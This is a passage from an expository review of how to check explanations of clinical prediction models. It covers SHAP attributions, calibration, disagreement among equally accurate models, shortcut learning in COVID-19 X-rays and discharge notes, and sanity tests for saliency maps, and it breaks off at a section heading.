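A model can pass all the overall tests and still be badly wrong for a rare kind of patient. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it underestimates risk by 30 percentage points for the 2% of patients on dialysis and is exactly right for everyone else. Its excess error is only 0.0018, so it scores about 0.152, nearly as good as the strongest rival in the table.

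A test in that group would easily reveal such a large error, but smaller errors are harder to find. If the model predicts an average of 20% for 100 dialysis patients and 30 of them return, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 21% to 39%, which only just excludes 20%. With 50 patients and the same rates, the test would be inconclusive. Analysts can also miss errors in groups they don't think to test.

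In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much predictions for the same patient can vary among models that perform well overall. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied them to the same 100 patients. The models differed in their algorithm, their handling of inputs and missing data, the hospital that supplied the training data and the random sample of patients.

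With 10,000 training patients per model, the average AUC was above 0.9. The middle 95% of the predictions for a patient spanned an average of 4 percentage points when only the random sample varied, but 39 points when everything varied. For one patient, the latter range was 99 points. Increasing the training sample from 400 to 10,000 greatly reduced the range due to sampling but hardly changed the disagreement due to the other choices. At a threshold of 10% risk for recommending surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a given patient.

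The larger training sets were synthetic, and some of the variation came from applying models trained in Rome or Malmö to patients in Leuven. A hospital that trains on its own patients should see less variation. But if two models' predictions for a patient differ by 39 points and their average predictions are similar, the attributions on the two charts must differ by about 39 points in total.

A chart for a single patient should therefore show some measure of uncertainty. Developers could retrain the model on resampled patients and with other reasonable modelling choices, recompute the attributions each time, and print the range. The doctor might then see "prior admissions: +12 points (3 to 19)" instead of just "+12 points" (the range here is invented). Resampling alone would give a narrower range because it leaves out the effect of modelling choices. Even the wider range misses errors that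 all the versions share, such as those caused by the lack of dialysis patients in the training data. The software could withhold the prediction and the chart for patients unlike almost anyone in those data. Barreñada and colleagues suggest requiring at least 10 patients' worth of information behind each prediction.

### What the guidelines ask for

The main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), covers performance but does not require post hoc explanations such as SHAP charts. Its 27 reporting items include the method of tuning and internal validation, the measures of performance, results with confidence intervals for key subgroups, and differences in performance among hospitals if the researchers examined them. A study of a bad model can satisfy the whole checklist, because the checklist covers what researchers report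 and does not test the model's quality.

Collins and colleagues refer readers to a separate tool for judging quality, which Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) have since published in *PROBAST+AI*. The tool has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Its four domains are the patients and data sources, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review that applied the tool to explained models. The analysis domain covers several of the checks above, including sample size, validation, leakage and overfitting. None of the domains covers explanations, so a good rating supports the predictions but not the method used to explain them.

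*Ten key considerations* is meant to fill this gap. It puts calibration and clinical utility before SHAP and recommends checking whether the explanations are stable and medically plausible. The paper presents its advice as an addition to TRIPOD+AI, but it overstates how far the guideline already covers explanation. It cites item 12e as a requirement for "performance + interpretability", but the item mentions only measures and plots of model performance.

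It is sensible to require clinical utility of a model that will guide care, but utility is weak evidence that the model's attributions are right. Researchers usually assess utility by testing whether treating patients above some risk threshold does more good than treating everyone or no one. The invented model that ranks prior admissions and haemoglobin in the wrong order predicts risks of 33%, 15%, 25% and 7% where the true risks are 34%, 22%, 18% and 6%. At a threshold of 10%, it selects the same patients as the true risks would, so its utility at that threshold is perfect even though its chart is misleading.

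### Clinical studies that explain weak models

Researchers often publish explanations without the evidence needed to judge the model. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies of machine learning in surgery. Of these, 56 explained their models, most often with SHAP, but only 39 reported calibration, so at least 17 explained a model without reporting how well its predicted risks matched observed rates. Dong and colleagues did not count how many of the explained models predicted poorly.

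Some reviewers respond to weak studies by asking for more explanation. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models in cancer care, reports that many published machine learning models have a high risk of bias, mainly because of small samples and uncorrected overfitting. It also calls the lack of interpretability reporting a critical issue. Adding SHAP charts to an overfitted model would make the model more transparent, but it wouldn't make the study's findings about cancer more reliable.

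The example in *Ten key considerations* shows why each case needs its own judgement. Yang and colleagues predicted *E. coli* infection in 52,554 intensive care patients, 7.9% of whom had it. The best of their eight models had an AUC of 0.745, which *Ten key considerations* calls modest for clinical use. The team still used SHAP to identify sex, age, sepsis, sedatives and potassium as the leading predictors, and put the model online to estimate individual risk.

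The AUC alone is no reason to dismiss that list, since a much higher AUC may not be possible from early records. The model was also well calibrated and outperformed seven alternatives, but all the data came from one centre, so the list may not apply elsewhere. The list still has better support than the pneumonia study's three charts of influential inputs. Recalibration might make that study's two machine learning models perform better than the constant prediction, but until they have been recalibrated and retested, their charts are useful mainly for finding out what went wrong.

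## Checking whether equally accurate models give the same explanation

Several models can pass a hospital's performance tests about equally well and still produce different SHAP charts. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. The models that predict about as well as the best one form the Rashomon set. With the Brier score as the measure, the set is

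$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f:\ \mathrm{Brier}(f)\le \mathrm{Brier}(f_{\text{best}})+\varepsilon\}$$

where ε is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. Fisher and colleagues compare models with a fixed reference instead of the best one. The reference could be a flowchart that an emergency department already uses.

### Why many models predict equally well

*Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (2023) cites Breiman's original example, a linear regression on five variables chosen from 30. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and several may well give almost equally accurate predictions.

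Noise in the outcomes makes such models harder to tell apart. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring Rashomon sets, cites theoretical work showing that noisy data lead to large Rashomon sets and that finite data make several equally good models inevitable. Suppose two versions of the readmission model typically differ by 5 percentage points in their predictions, and the hospital tests both on 2,000 patients (all figures for this model are invented). Because chance plays a large part in who returns, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their Brier scores is about ±0.0017, so the hospital would usually miss a true difference of 0.001.

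More patients would narrow the interval, but some models would still tie. The earlier model that halved every deviation and the one that reversed the order of the inputs get the true risk wrong in different ways, but both scored 0.1525, so no number of patients could separate them by Brier score.

The hospital can detect this situation by comparing the two models' predictions for each patient. If the predictions typically differ by 8 points, at least one model is typically 4 or more points from the true risk, so its excess error is at least 0.0016. If both models were close to the true risk, their predictions would be similar and, by the bound on attribution error, so would their conditional Shapley values. But interventional Shapley values can differ even when both models are perfect.

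### Two laboratory tests with identical results

Suppose two laboratory tests always give the same value, and risk is 1 percentage point higher for each extra unit. A patient's value is *z* units above average. Three linear models predict the same risk for every patient, but their attributions differ.

| The model's formula uses | Interventional attributions (test 1, test 2) | Conditional attributions (test 1, test 2) |
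|---|---|---|
| test 1 | *z*, 0 | *z*/2, *z*/2 |
| test 2 | 0, *z* | *z*/2, *z*/2 |
| 3 × test 1 − 2 × test 2 | 3*z*, −2*z* | *z*/2, *z*/2 |

Each interventional attribution is the test's coefficient times *z*. If *z* is 4, the third model's chart shows +12 points for test 1 and −8 for test 2. A doctor would take a high result on test 2 as a good sign, although patients with high results return more often. The chart can mislead in this way even when the model predicts every patient's true risk exactly.

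Many training methods penalise large coefficients, so they would avoid the third formula. But without a penalty, a regression on a few hundred patients can easily give large, opposite coefficients to two nearly identical inputs, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit.

The conditional attributions are the same for all three models because knowing either test result is enough to know the prediction, so the two tests get equal credit. This agreement does not show that both tests matter, and we cannot tell from the records because the two results are always identical. The models' predictions diverge once the results differ. If the laboratory recalibrates test 2 so that it reads one unit higher, the first model's prediction stays the same, the second's rises by 1 point and the third's falls by 2.

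### Disagreement as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues measured how much explanations vary among good models. For each of 81 simulated data sets, they took the ten best models, all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy, and ranked the inputs in each one by average SHAP value. In one data set, the same input ranked first of 20 in one model and 11th in another. Across the data sets, an input's highest and lowest ranks differed by an average of about 10% of the number of inputs, but for some inputs the gap was much larger.

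They then asked whether agreement among the ten models indicates that their explanations match the true formula. They measured agreement between explanations by the rank correlation of two models' input orderings, and agreement between predictions by the share of cases that two models labeled the same way. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with correct directions and correct rankings across data sets.

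| Method and kind of agreement | Correlation with correct directions | Correlation with correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, between explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP, between predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME, between explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME, between predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

Agreement between models' explanations was a good guide to whether the ranking of inputs was right, while agreement between their predictions was almost useless. Wang and colleagues call agreement between explanations consistently more informative, but both kinds of agreement were about equally weak guides to the direction of SHAP effects. A hospital whose models agree on the order of the inputs therefore has less assurance about whether each input raises or lowers risk than about the order itself.

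The correlation of 0.792 is probably due partly to how easy it was to rank the inputs in each data set. If two inputs are almost equally important, a small error in any model can reverse their order, which lowers both agreement and correctness. If their importance differs greatly, most models will rank them correctly. Agreement remains just as useful a warning, but high agreement mostly supports the large differences on a chart.

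### Whether the type of model determines the explanation

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models with identical predictions can have different explanations, and that a difference in hypothesis class is the cause. A hypothesis class is a type of model, such as linear formulas or ensembles of trees.

The main experiment compared logistic regression and four tree ensembles on 24 data sets. Thackshanaramana selected the test cases that all five models labelled the same way, computed SHAP values for each model, and correlated the feature rankings for every pair of models. Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the regression.

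These models were equivalent only in their yes-or-no labels. With a cut-off of 50%, predicted risks of 55% and 95% get the same label, although their attributions must add up to very different totals. In the readmission example, few patients have a risk above 50%, so a model that predicts 20% for everyone would give nearly all of them the same label as an excellent model, even though its attributions would all be zero.

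The regression was also less accurate, averaging 79.2% compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree ensembles, so some of the disagreement may come from its larger excess error. If two models predicted the same risk for every patient, their exact conditional Shapley values would be identical, even if the models were of different types.

The paper's theorem does not remove this difficulty. It assumes that the true relationship contains an interaction. A linear model cannot represent an interaction, so its excess error never disappears, however many patients it learns from. The theorem exempts types of model that can approximate the same relationships. Large tree ensembles and large neural networks can both approximate almost any relationship, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a lasting gap between them, although a smaller comparison in the paper found one.

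| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Explanations from two neural networks differed almost as much as those from two models of different types. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the account and suggests that the difference arises because the networks were trained from different random starting points.

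The paper's strongest evidence is an experiment that kept the training and test data fixed. Explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of 0.369, while those from XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000. But XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so changing the seed probably produced the same model. This control therefore does not measure how much the explanations of two different tree ensembles would differ.

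The software may also contribute to the differences. Thackshanaramana explained the trees with TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree models, and the regression with Kernel SHAP. Repeated runs gave nearly the same values, which rules out random variation as the main cause, but the two programs can fill in missing inputs differently. A better test would use one program for all the models and match the models on predicted risk.

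The experiments show that models can assign the same labels but have different explanations. They give hospitals another reason to compare models of different types.

Explanation methods can also create or hide disagreement between models. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two data sets, one on house prices and one on wine quality, and kept those with errors within 15% of the lowest. When they compared two models on the same case, SHAP gave them different top inputs 10% to 12% of the time. They then changed those inputs slightly to test whether each model was more sensitive to its own top input than the other model was. In 66% to 76% of the disagreements, the models did not show this pattern. A mismatch does not prove that SHAP was wrong, because SHAP averages over many combinations of inputs, while the test changes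 one input at a time.

LIME, by contrast, ranked the same input first for nearly all the models, including 27 models of two types on the wine data. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether that input really dominated or LIME was hiding differences among the models.

### Comparisons in clinical data

Hospital data show both agreement and disagreement between models' explanations. In *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) trained four types of model to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. The AUCs were 0.871 for a random forest, 0.863 for another tree ensemble, 0.855 for logistic regression and 0.816 for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as independent.

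The rankings were broadly similar. A score for the patient's level of consciousness came first in three of the four models, and age and ventilation were important in all of them. The explanations for individual patients were less consistent. For one patient with a temperature of 40.6 °C, the influence of temperature differed between models, though several other factors had similar effects. In both the random forest and the regression, this temperature was the second strongest factor in favour of survival. Stenwig and colleagues found several effects like this that did not fit common medical theory.

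The predicted risks were also inaccurate. Among patients to whom the random forest gave a 60% risk of death, about 30% died. Despite an AUC of 0.871, then, this model's predictions were not close to the true risk, and some of the differences among the charts may reflect the models' different errors.

Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning*, made a better-controlled comparison. They used records of 4,080 deceased donors in Germany to predict whether surgeons would transplant at least one of the donor's kidneys or discard both. A regression, two tree ensembles, a neural network and an average of the four had AUCs between 0.842 and 0.870. The researchers explained every model with the same SHAP method, reference patients and probability scale. The donor's age and measures of kidney function dominated the explanations of all five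 models.

This agreement concerns broad groups of inputs. The records contained several versions of the same measurement, such as a donor's lowest, highest and latest creatinine (a marker of kidney function). When Schliephacke and colleagues searched for the best set of inputs, sets that predicted about equally well usually differed a lot. Their results support the claim that kidney function matters, but they don't establish which creatinine value matters most.

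A high correlation between rankings can also hide differences that affect care. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries*, the importance of the inputs correlated strongly across three models, a logistic regression and two tree ensembles. But poor nutrition and moisture were highly important only in the logistic regression, while smoking was important only in the tree ensembles. A nurse using these rankings to choose targets for prevention could choose different ones depending on the model.

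### Using all the good models

When the charts disagree, the simplest response is to average them, but the average can preserve an error, as it did in some of the simulations by Wang and colleagues. For the two identical laboratory tests, averaging the three interventional charts gives 4*z*/3 for test 1 and −*z*/3 for test 2, so test 2 still looks protective.

Fisher and colleagues instead report a range, called model class reliance, from the lowest to the highest permutation importance that an input has in any model in the Rashomon set. A range from 1.05 to 1.20 means every good model relies on the input, because shuffling it raises the error by at least 5%. A range from 1.00 to 1.20 means at least one good model does not rely on it. The two identical tests would each have a range starting at 1 or lower, which correctly indicates that neither is indispensable.

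The range covers only the type of model the analyst specified in advance, and when the paper appeared, nobody had a general way to compute it for neural networks. It can also change greatly with the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 resamples from a simulated data set of 124 cases. The number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. On their scale, where 0 means unimportant, one input's range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that some good models don't rely on the input, while the second suggests that they all do.

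Their own method combines resampling with the Rashomon set. For each of *B* resamples, it finds all the good models and calculates the share in which input *j* has an importance of at most *k*. It then averages the shares:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RID}}_j(k)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\text{good models in resample } b \text{ with importance of } j \le k}{\text{all good models in resample } b}$$

Calculating this for every *k* gives a distribution of importance. In four simulations with known formulas, the ranges computed from a single training set contained the importance calculated from the true formula on new data about 95% of the time. Each competing method almost always missed it for at least one input.

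Donnelly and colleagues also applied the method to HIV-infected cells, to find genes associated with high levels of the virus's RNA. One gene had a 78.4% probability of having an importance above zero, the highest of any gene, and researchers had not previously linked it to HIV. Model class reliance could not have identified it, because the range it gave for the gene's importance included zero in 96.2% of the resamples. The cells came from only two donors, so the finding justifies further experiments but isn't evidence about patients in general.

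The method requires a list of all the good models. When the paper appeared, this was possible only for decision trees, linear models and close relatives of linear models. The method's guarantee about the true importance also assumes that models with nearly the same prediction error as the true model have nearly the same variable importance. The two identical tests violate this assumption for any measure that doesn't account for the relationship between them, such as permutation importance. If only test 1 affects the outcome, a model that uses only test 2 predicts just as well but gives all the importance to test 2.

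Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, report only statements that hold for every good model. In one example, they explain a case where a formula makes the first two inputs equally important, the third less important and the fourth irrelevant. They trained five neural networks and averaged the attributions. The average was 4.65 for the second input and 3.90 for the first, which wrongly ranks the second higher. Four of the networks gave the same ranking, but the other, which was the second most accurate, reversed it. Under the consensus rule, the explanation ranks the first two inputs above the third but leaves their order open. It omits the fourth input because its attribution is positive in some networks and negative in others.

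A larger tolerance admits more models and leaves fewer statements that hold in all of them, so the analyst has to choose how cautious to be. Laberge and colleagues also removed strongly correlated inputs before one of their analyses, which is sensible because the rule may otherwise discard too much. For example, it would leave no statement about either of the two identical laboratory tests, because each test's attribution differs across the three models, even though the tests together add *z* points in every model. Giving the pair a joint attribution would solve this problem.

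### When all the models make the same mistake

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the models may be wrong in the same way. Suppose that both low and high potassium raise the risk of readmission. Several linear regressions may all give potassium an attribution near zero, because a straight line cannot rise at both ends. Refitting them on resampled patients would repeat the mistake and make the analyst more confident in it.

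Adding tree ensembles would probably expose the error, but not mistakes caused by gaps in the records, such as missing information about help at home. We also can't tell from the agreement between the two intensive care models whether the link they both used between high temperature and better survival was a real pattern among those patients or a shared error.

### A procedure for a hospital

A hospital that wants to use a model's explanations as evidence about patients could take the following steps.

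1. **Group the inputs.** Give inputs that measure nearly the same thing, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit, a joint attribution.
2. **Train different types of model.** Include a penalised regression, a regression with curves and interactions chosen by clinicians, a tree ensemble and a neural network, and train each on several resamples of the patients. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* compares the SHAP rankings of its three best models, which is good practice, but all three are boosted tree ensembles.
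3. **Keep the good ones.** Recalibrate the models, test them on the same new patients, and keep those within a tolerance fixed beforehand, such as 0.001 on the Brier score.
4. **Compare predicted risks.** Large differences for the same patients prove that at least one model is far from the true risk.
5. **Compare explanations.** Use one method, one set of reference patients and one scale for all the models, and check the sign, order and size of each attribution.
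6. **Report the disagreement.** State how many models the developers trained and kept, the tolerance, and the range of each attribution.

The next table applies the last two steps to one patient, using invented figures. Each model's average prediction is 20%, and all attributions are in percentage points.

| Input | Tree ensemble | Neural network | Regression | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
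| Prior admissions | +10 | +8 | +9 | Raises predicted risk by 8 to 10 |
| Haemoglobin and haematocrit | +5 | +6 | +3 | Raises predicted risk by 3 to 6 |
| Length of stay | +4 | +1 | +5 | Raises predicted risk by 1 to 5 |
| Number of medications | −1 | +2 | −2 | Direction uncertain |
| Predicted risk | 38% | 37% | 35% | 35% to 38% |

All three models give prior admissions the largest attribution, so the hospital can report that. It should not rank the blood tests against length of stay, because the regression reverses their order.

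Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each patient, the average rank correlation between every pair of models' attributions. When the score across four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same data used to test them, and the score predicts agreement with another model, not with the true risk. A hospital could still treat a low score as a reason not to claim which factors matter most for that patient.

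Comparing equally accurate models is unnecessary when a patient asks why the hospital's own model flagged them. The chart should show that model's attributions, even if every other good model would give different ones.

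## Checking for shortcuts and for faults in the explanation method

A model can test well and agree with other models while relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the development data for nonmedical reasons. Such a model can be very accurate until it is used in a hospital where the pattern is absent. Even a correct explanation of it will reveal little about the disease. An explanation can also be wrong about the model because the method that produced it is faulty. Someone who sees an odd chart or heat map has to find out which problem caused it.

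### A COVID-19 detector that relied on image markers

In 2020, many research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out how the networks detected it. The researchers began with the kind of data the earlier groups had used. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single US hospital, and the COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from journal articles. A network could therefore separate the classes by any systematic difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering.

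They also assembled a second data set from better-matched sources, all in one Spanish hospital region. They tested each network on new images from its own data set and on images from the other.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same data set | AUC on the other data set |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital and public collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. Better-matched sources did not prevent the drop. One reason may be the direction of the X-ray beam. According to DeGrave and colleagues' figures for the Spanish images, the beam passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the COVID-19 images but only 4.7% of the others.

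DeGrave and colleagues also tested two explanations for the drop that did not involve shortcuts. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the networks' complexity did not cause it. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not cause it either.

Saliency maps then showed that the networks sometimes used the lungs, but often used the letters that label the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, or the edges of the image. The researchers also trained generative networks to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 look like X-rays of patients with it, and vice versa. These networks changed the density of the lungs, which makes medical sense, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the image borders. The original classifiers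 reliably assigned the altered images to their new class.

To confirm that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network must have relied on other features there too. When the researchers instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect than the markers. These figures come from one pair of images, but they show that the saliency maps had highlighted something the network used.

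Testing at another hospital would not expose every shortcut. In both data sets, patients' positions differed in similar ways between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images, so a network could exploit this difference in either. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

The saliency maps were valuable because they accurately showed what a flawed model relied on. They gave developers a reason to distrust an AUC of 0.99, although radiologists could learn nothing about COVID-19 from them. A method that marked only the lungs would have produced more sensible-looking maps and hidden the fault.

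The remedy for shortcuts lies mostly in the data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help list the features a model might wrongly rely on. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says that simply collecting more images may not help, and that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular types of network.

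### Shortcuts in hospital records

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known case of a shortcut learned from hospital records. A model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die had learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment helped them survive. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied these patients the care that kept their risk low.

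An explanation that showed asthma as protective would have accurately described both the model and the data, but it would have been dangerous as advice about treatment. New patients from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The researchers noticed the pattern because they could read the model's rules, and they worried that a more accurate neural network trained on the same records had also learned it.

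Clinical notes create a different problem, because staff often write down what they expect to happen. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 planned spine operations, 438 of which were followed by discharge the next day. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model already trained on medical text, to predict next-day discharge from the notes. They had removed notes written too late, but SHAP still gave high attributions to words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". A note might say that a patient will probably go home tomorrow if the pain is under control. The model could then base its prediction on the surgeon's plan without learning what makes a patient ready to leave.

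The researchers masked the suspicious words in the training notes and trained the model again. They left the test notes unchanged.

| Model | AUC | Brier score | Share of predicted discharges that were right | Share of actual discharges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.093 | 61% | 68% |
| Retrained on masked notes | 0.85 | 0.071 | 66% | 57% |

The retrained model ranked patients slightly less well, but its predicted risks were more accurate. Its Brier score improved by 0.022, which suggests that the original model had at least that much excess error, despite its higher AUC. A team choosing by AUC would have kept the model that relied more on the surgeon's plan.

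Cho and colleagues did not mask random words for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from masking in general. Their rule for selecting notes may also have strengthened the shortcut, because it kept notes from the day before discharge for patients who left the next day but removed such notes for patients who stayed longer. Whether relying on these words is a fault depends on how the model is used. A manager planning beds may be happy with a model that picks up the surgeon's plan, while a researcher looking for the causes of a quick recovery would learn nothing from it.

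### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in these studies had some idea of what to look for, but an engineer who receives a finished model may not. DeGrave and colleagues knew that their positive and negative images came from different places. Cho and colleagues masked a word only if it had a high attribution and was on a list they had written beforehand.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation by deliberately building shortcuts into models. In one experiment, a network estimated the stage of bone development from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. They called a model flawed if adding the tag to other images changed more than 85% of its predictions to "before puberty", and normal if it changed fewer than 10%.

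They then measured how similar various saliency maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the ordinary gradient and for guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.

| Comparison | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
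|---|---|---|
| Flawed model's map of a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and normal models' maps of an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps can confirm a suspicion that the model relies on a visible tag (first row), but they also mark the tag when the model ignores it (second row), which would cause false alarms. On images without the tag, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for the flawed and normal models. The gradient maps differed more, but an engineer with only the flawed model has nothing to compare them with. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

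Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When participants had not been warned about shortcuts, their median rating of a flawed model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with one. After a warning, the median was still 3 with saliency maps but fell to 2 with explanations that test whether the model uses a concept the user names, such as stripes. Explanations therefore made people more cautious, but usually not enough to reject the model.

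*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Developers can also search the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, the data contain that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public data set, but not in three others that medical professionals had curated. It doesn't require an explanation of the clinical model, but someone has to think of each shortcut before building a detector for it.

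Developers should therefore write down possible shortcuts before they look at explanations. For the readmission model, the list might include ward codes, tests that doctors order only for very sick patients, and phrases in the notes about a planned return visit. If an explanation shows none of these, that gives some reassurance that the model isn't relying on them, but much less that it isn't relying on a shortcut nobody listed.

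### Randomising the model to test the method

These false alarms raise the possibility that some maps depend more on the image than on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing this by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that reflected that learning should change a great deal.

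Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. These two methods behaved rather like an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

Some other methods, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its value in a neutral reference image. After randomisation, the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original map, but the outline of a bird in the photograph was still visible. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

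A second version of the test randomises the labels instead. The researchers shuffled the labels among the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could only guess the labels of new images. Yet guided backpropagation marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and an analyst could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

Passing the test is not enough to show that a method works. A program that produced a new random pattern for every network would pass, because its maps would always change. Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images and the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random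 network. Hospitals should therefore run the test on the kind of images they use, and do further tests on any method that passes.

### What a mismatch with a radiologist's outline can show

Researchers often test medical saliency maps by checking whether they mark the disease. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, describes two influential tests on chest X-rays. Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on networks that detect pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and concluded that such maps need more scrutiny before use in medical imaging. In a 2022 paper, Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods. Grad-CAM did best, but the maps from all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

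The more recent *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* found an even larger gap on three-dimensional scans. A radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a standard network, 50 from each of three data sets. Only 37 marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the centre of the lesion. The paper reports better maps from its own model, which uses the newer DINOv2 image network. Those maps show the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. The maps could match the lesion even if these weights don't describe how the model reached its diagnosis.

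When a saliency map misses the lesion, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model relies on something else, as many of the COVID-19 maps did. Researchers sometimes overlook one of these possibilities. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* measures how much of each Grad-CAM map falls inside the brain, and treats a large share outside it as a sign of overfitting or inconsistent learning. That may be right, but Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so the method itself could spread some of the signal past the edge of the brain.

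Editing the image can help researchers tell a shortcut in the model from a fault in the explanation method. If the map marks an area, they can replace it with a similar patch from another patient and see whether the prediction changes.

| The map marks | Editing the marked area changes the prediction | Editing it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion | The model uses the lesion, and the map is right about that | The map looks plausible but is probably wrong about the model |
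| Somewhere else | The model uses a shortcut or other context, and the map has revealed it | The map is probably wrong |

The right-hand column includes the word "probably" because either of two findings, such as fluid around each lung, may be enough to produce the same prediction, so removing one may change nothing. Edits can also create images unlike any in the training data, so researchers need to compare their effects with those of random edits of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

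### Tests with a planted answer

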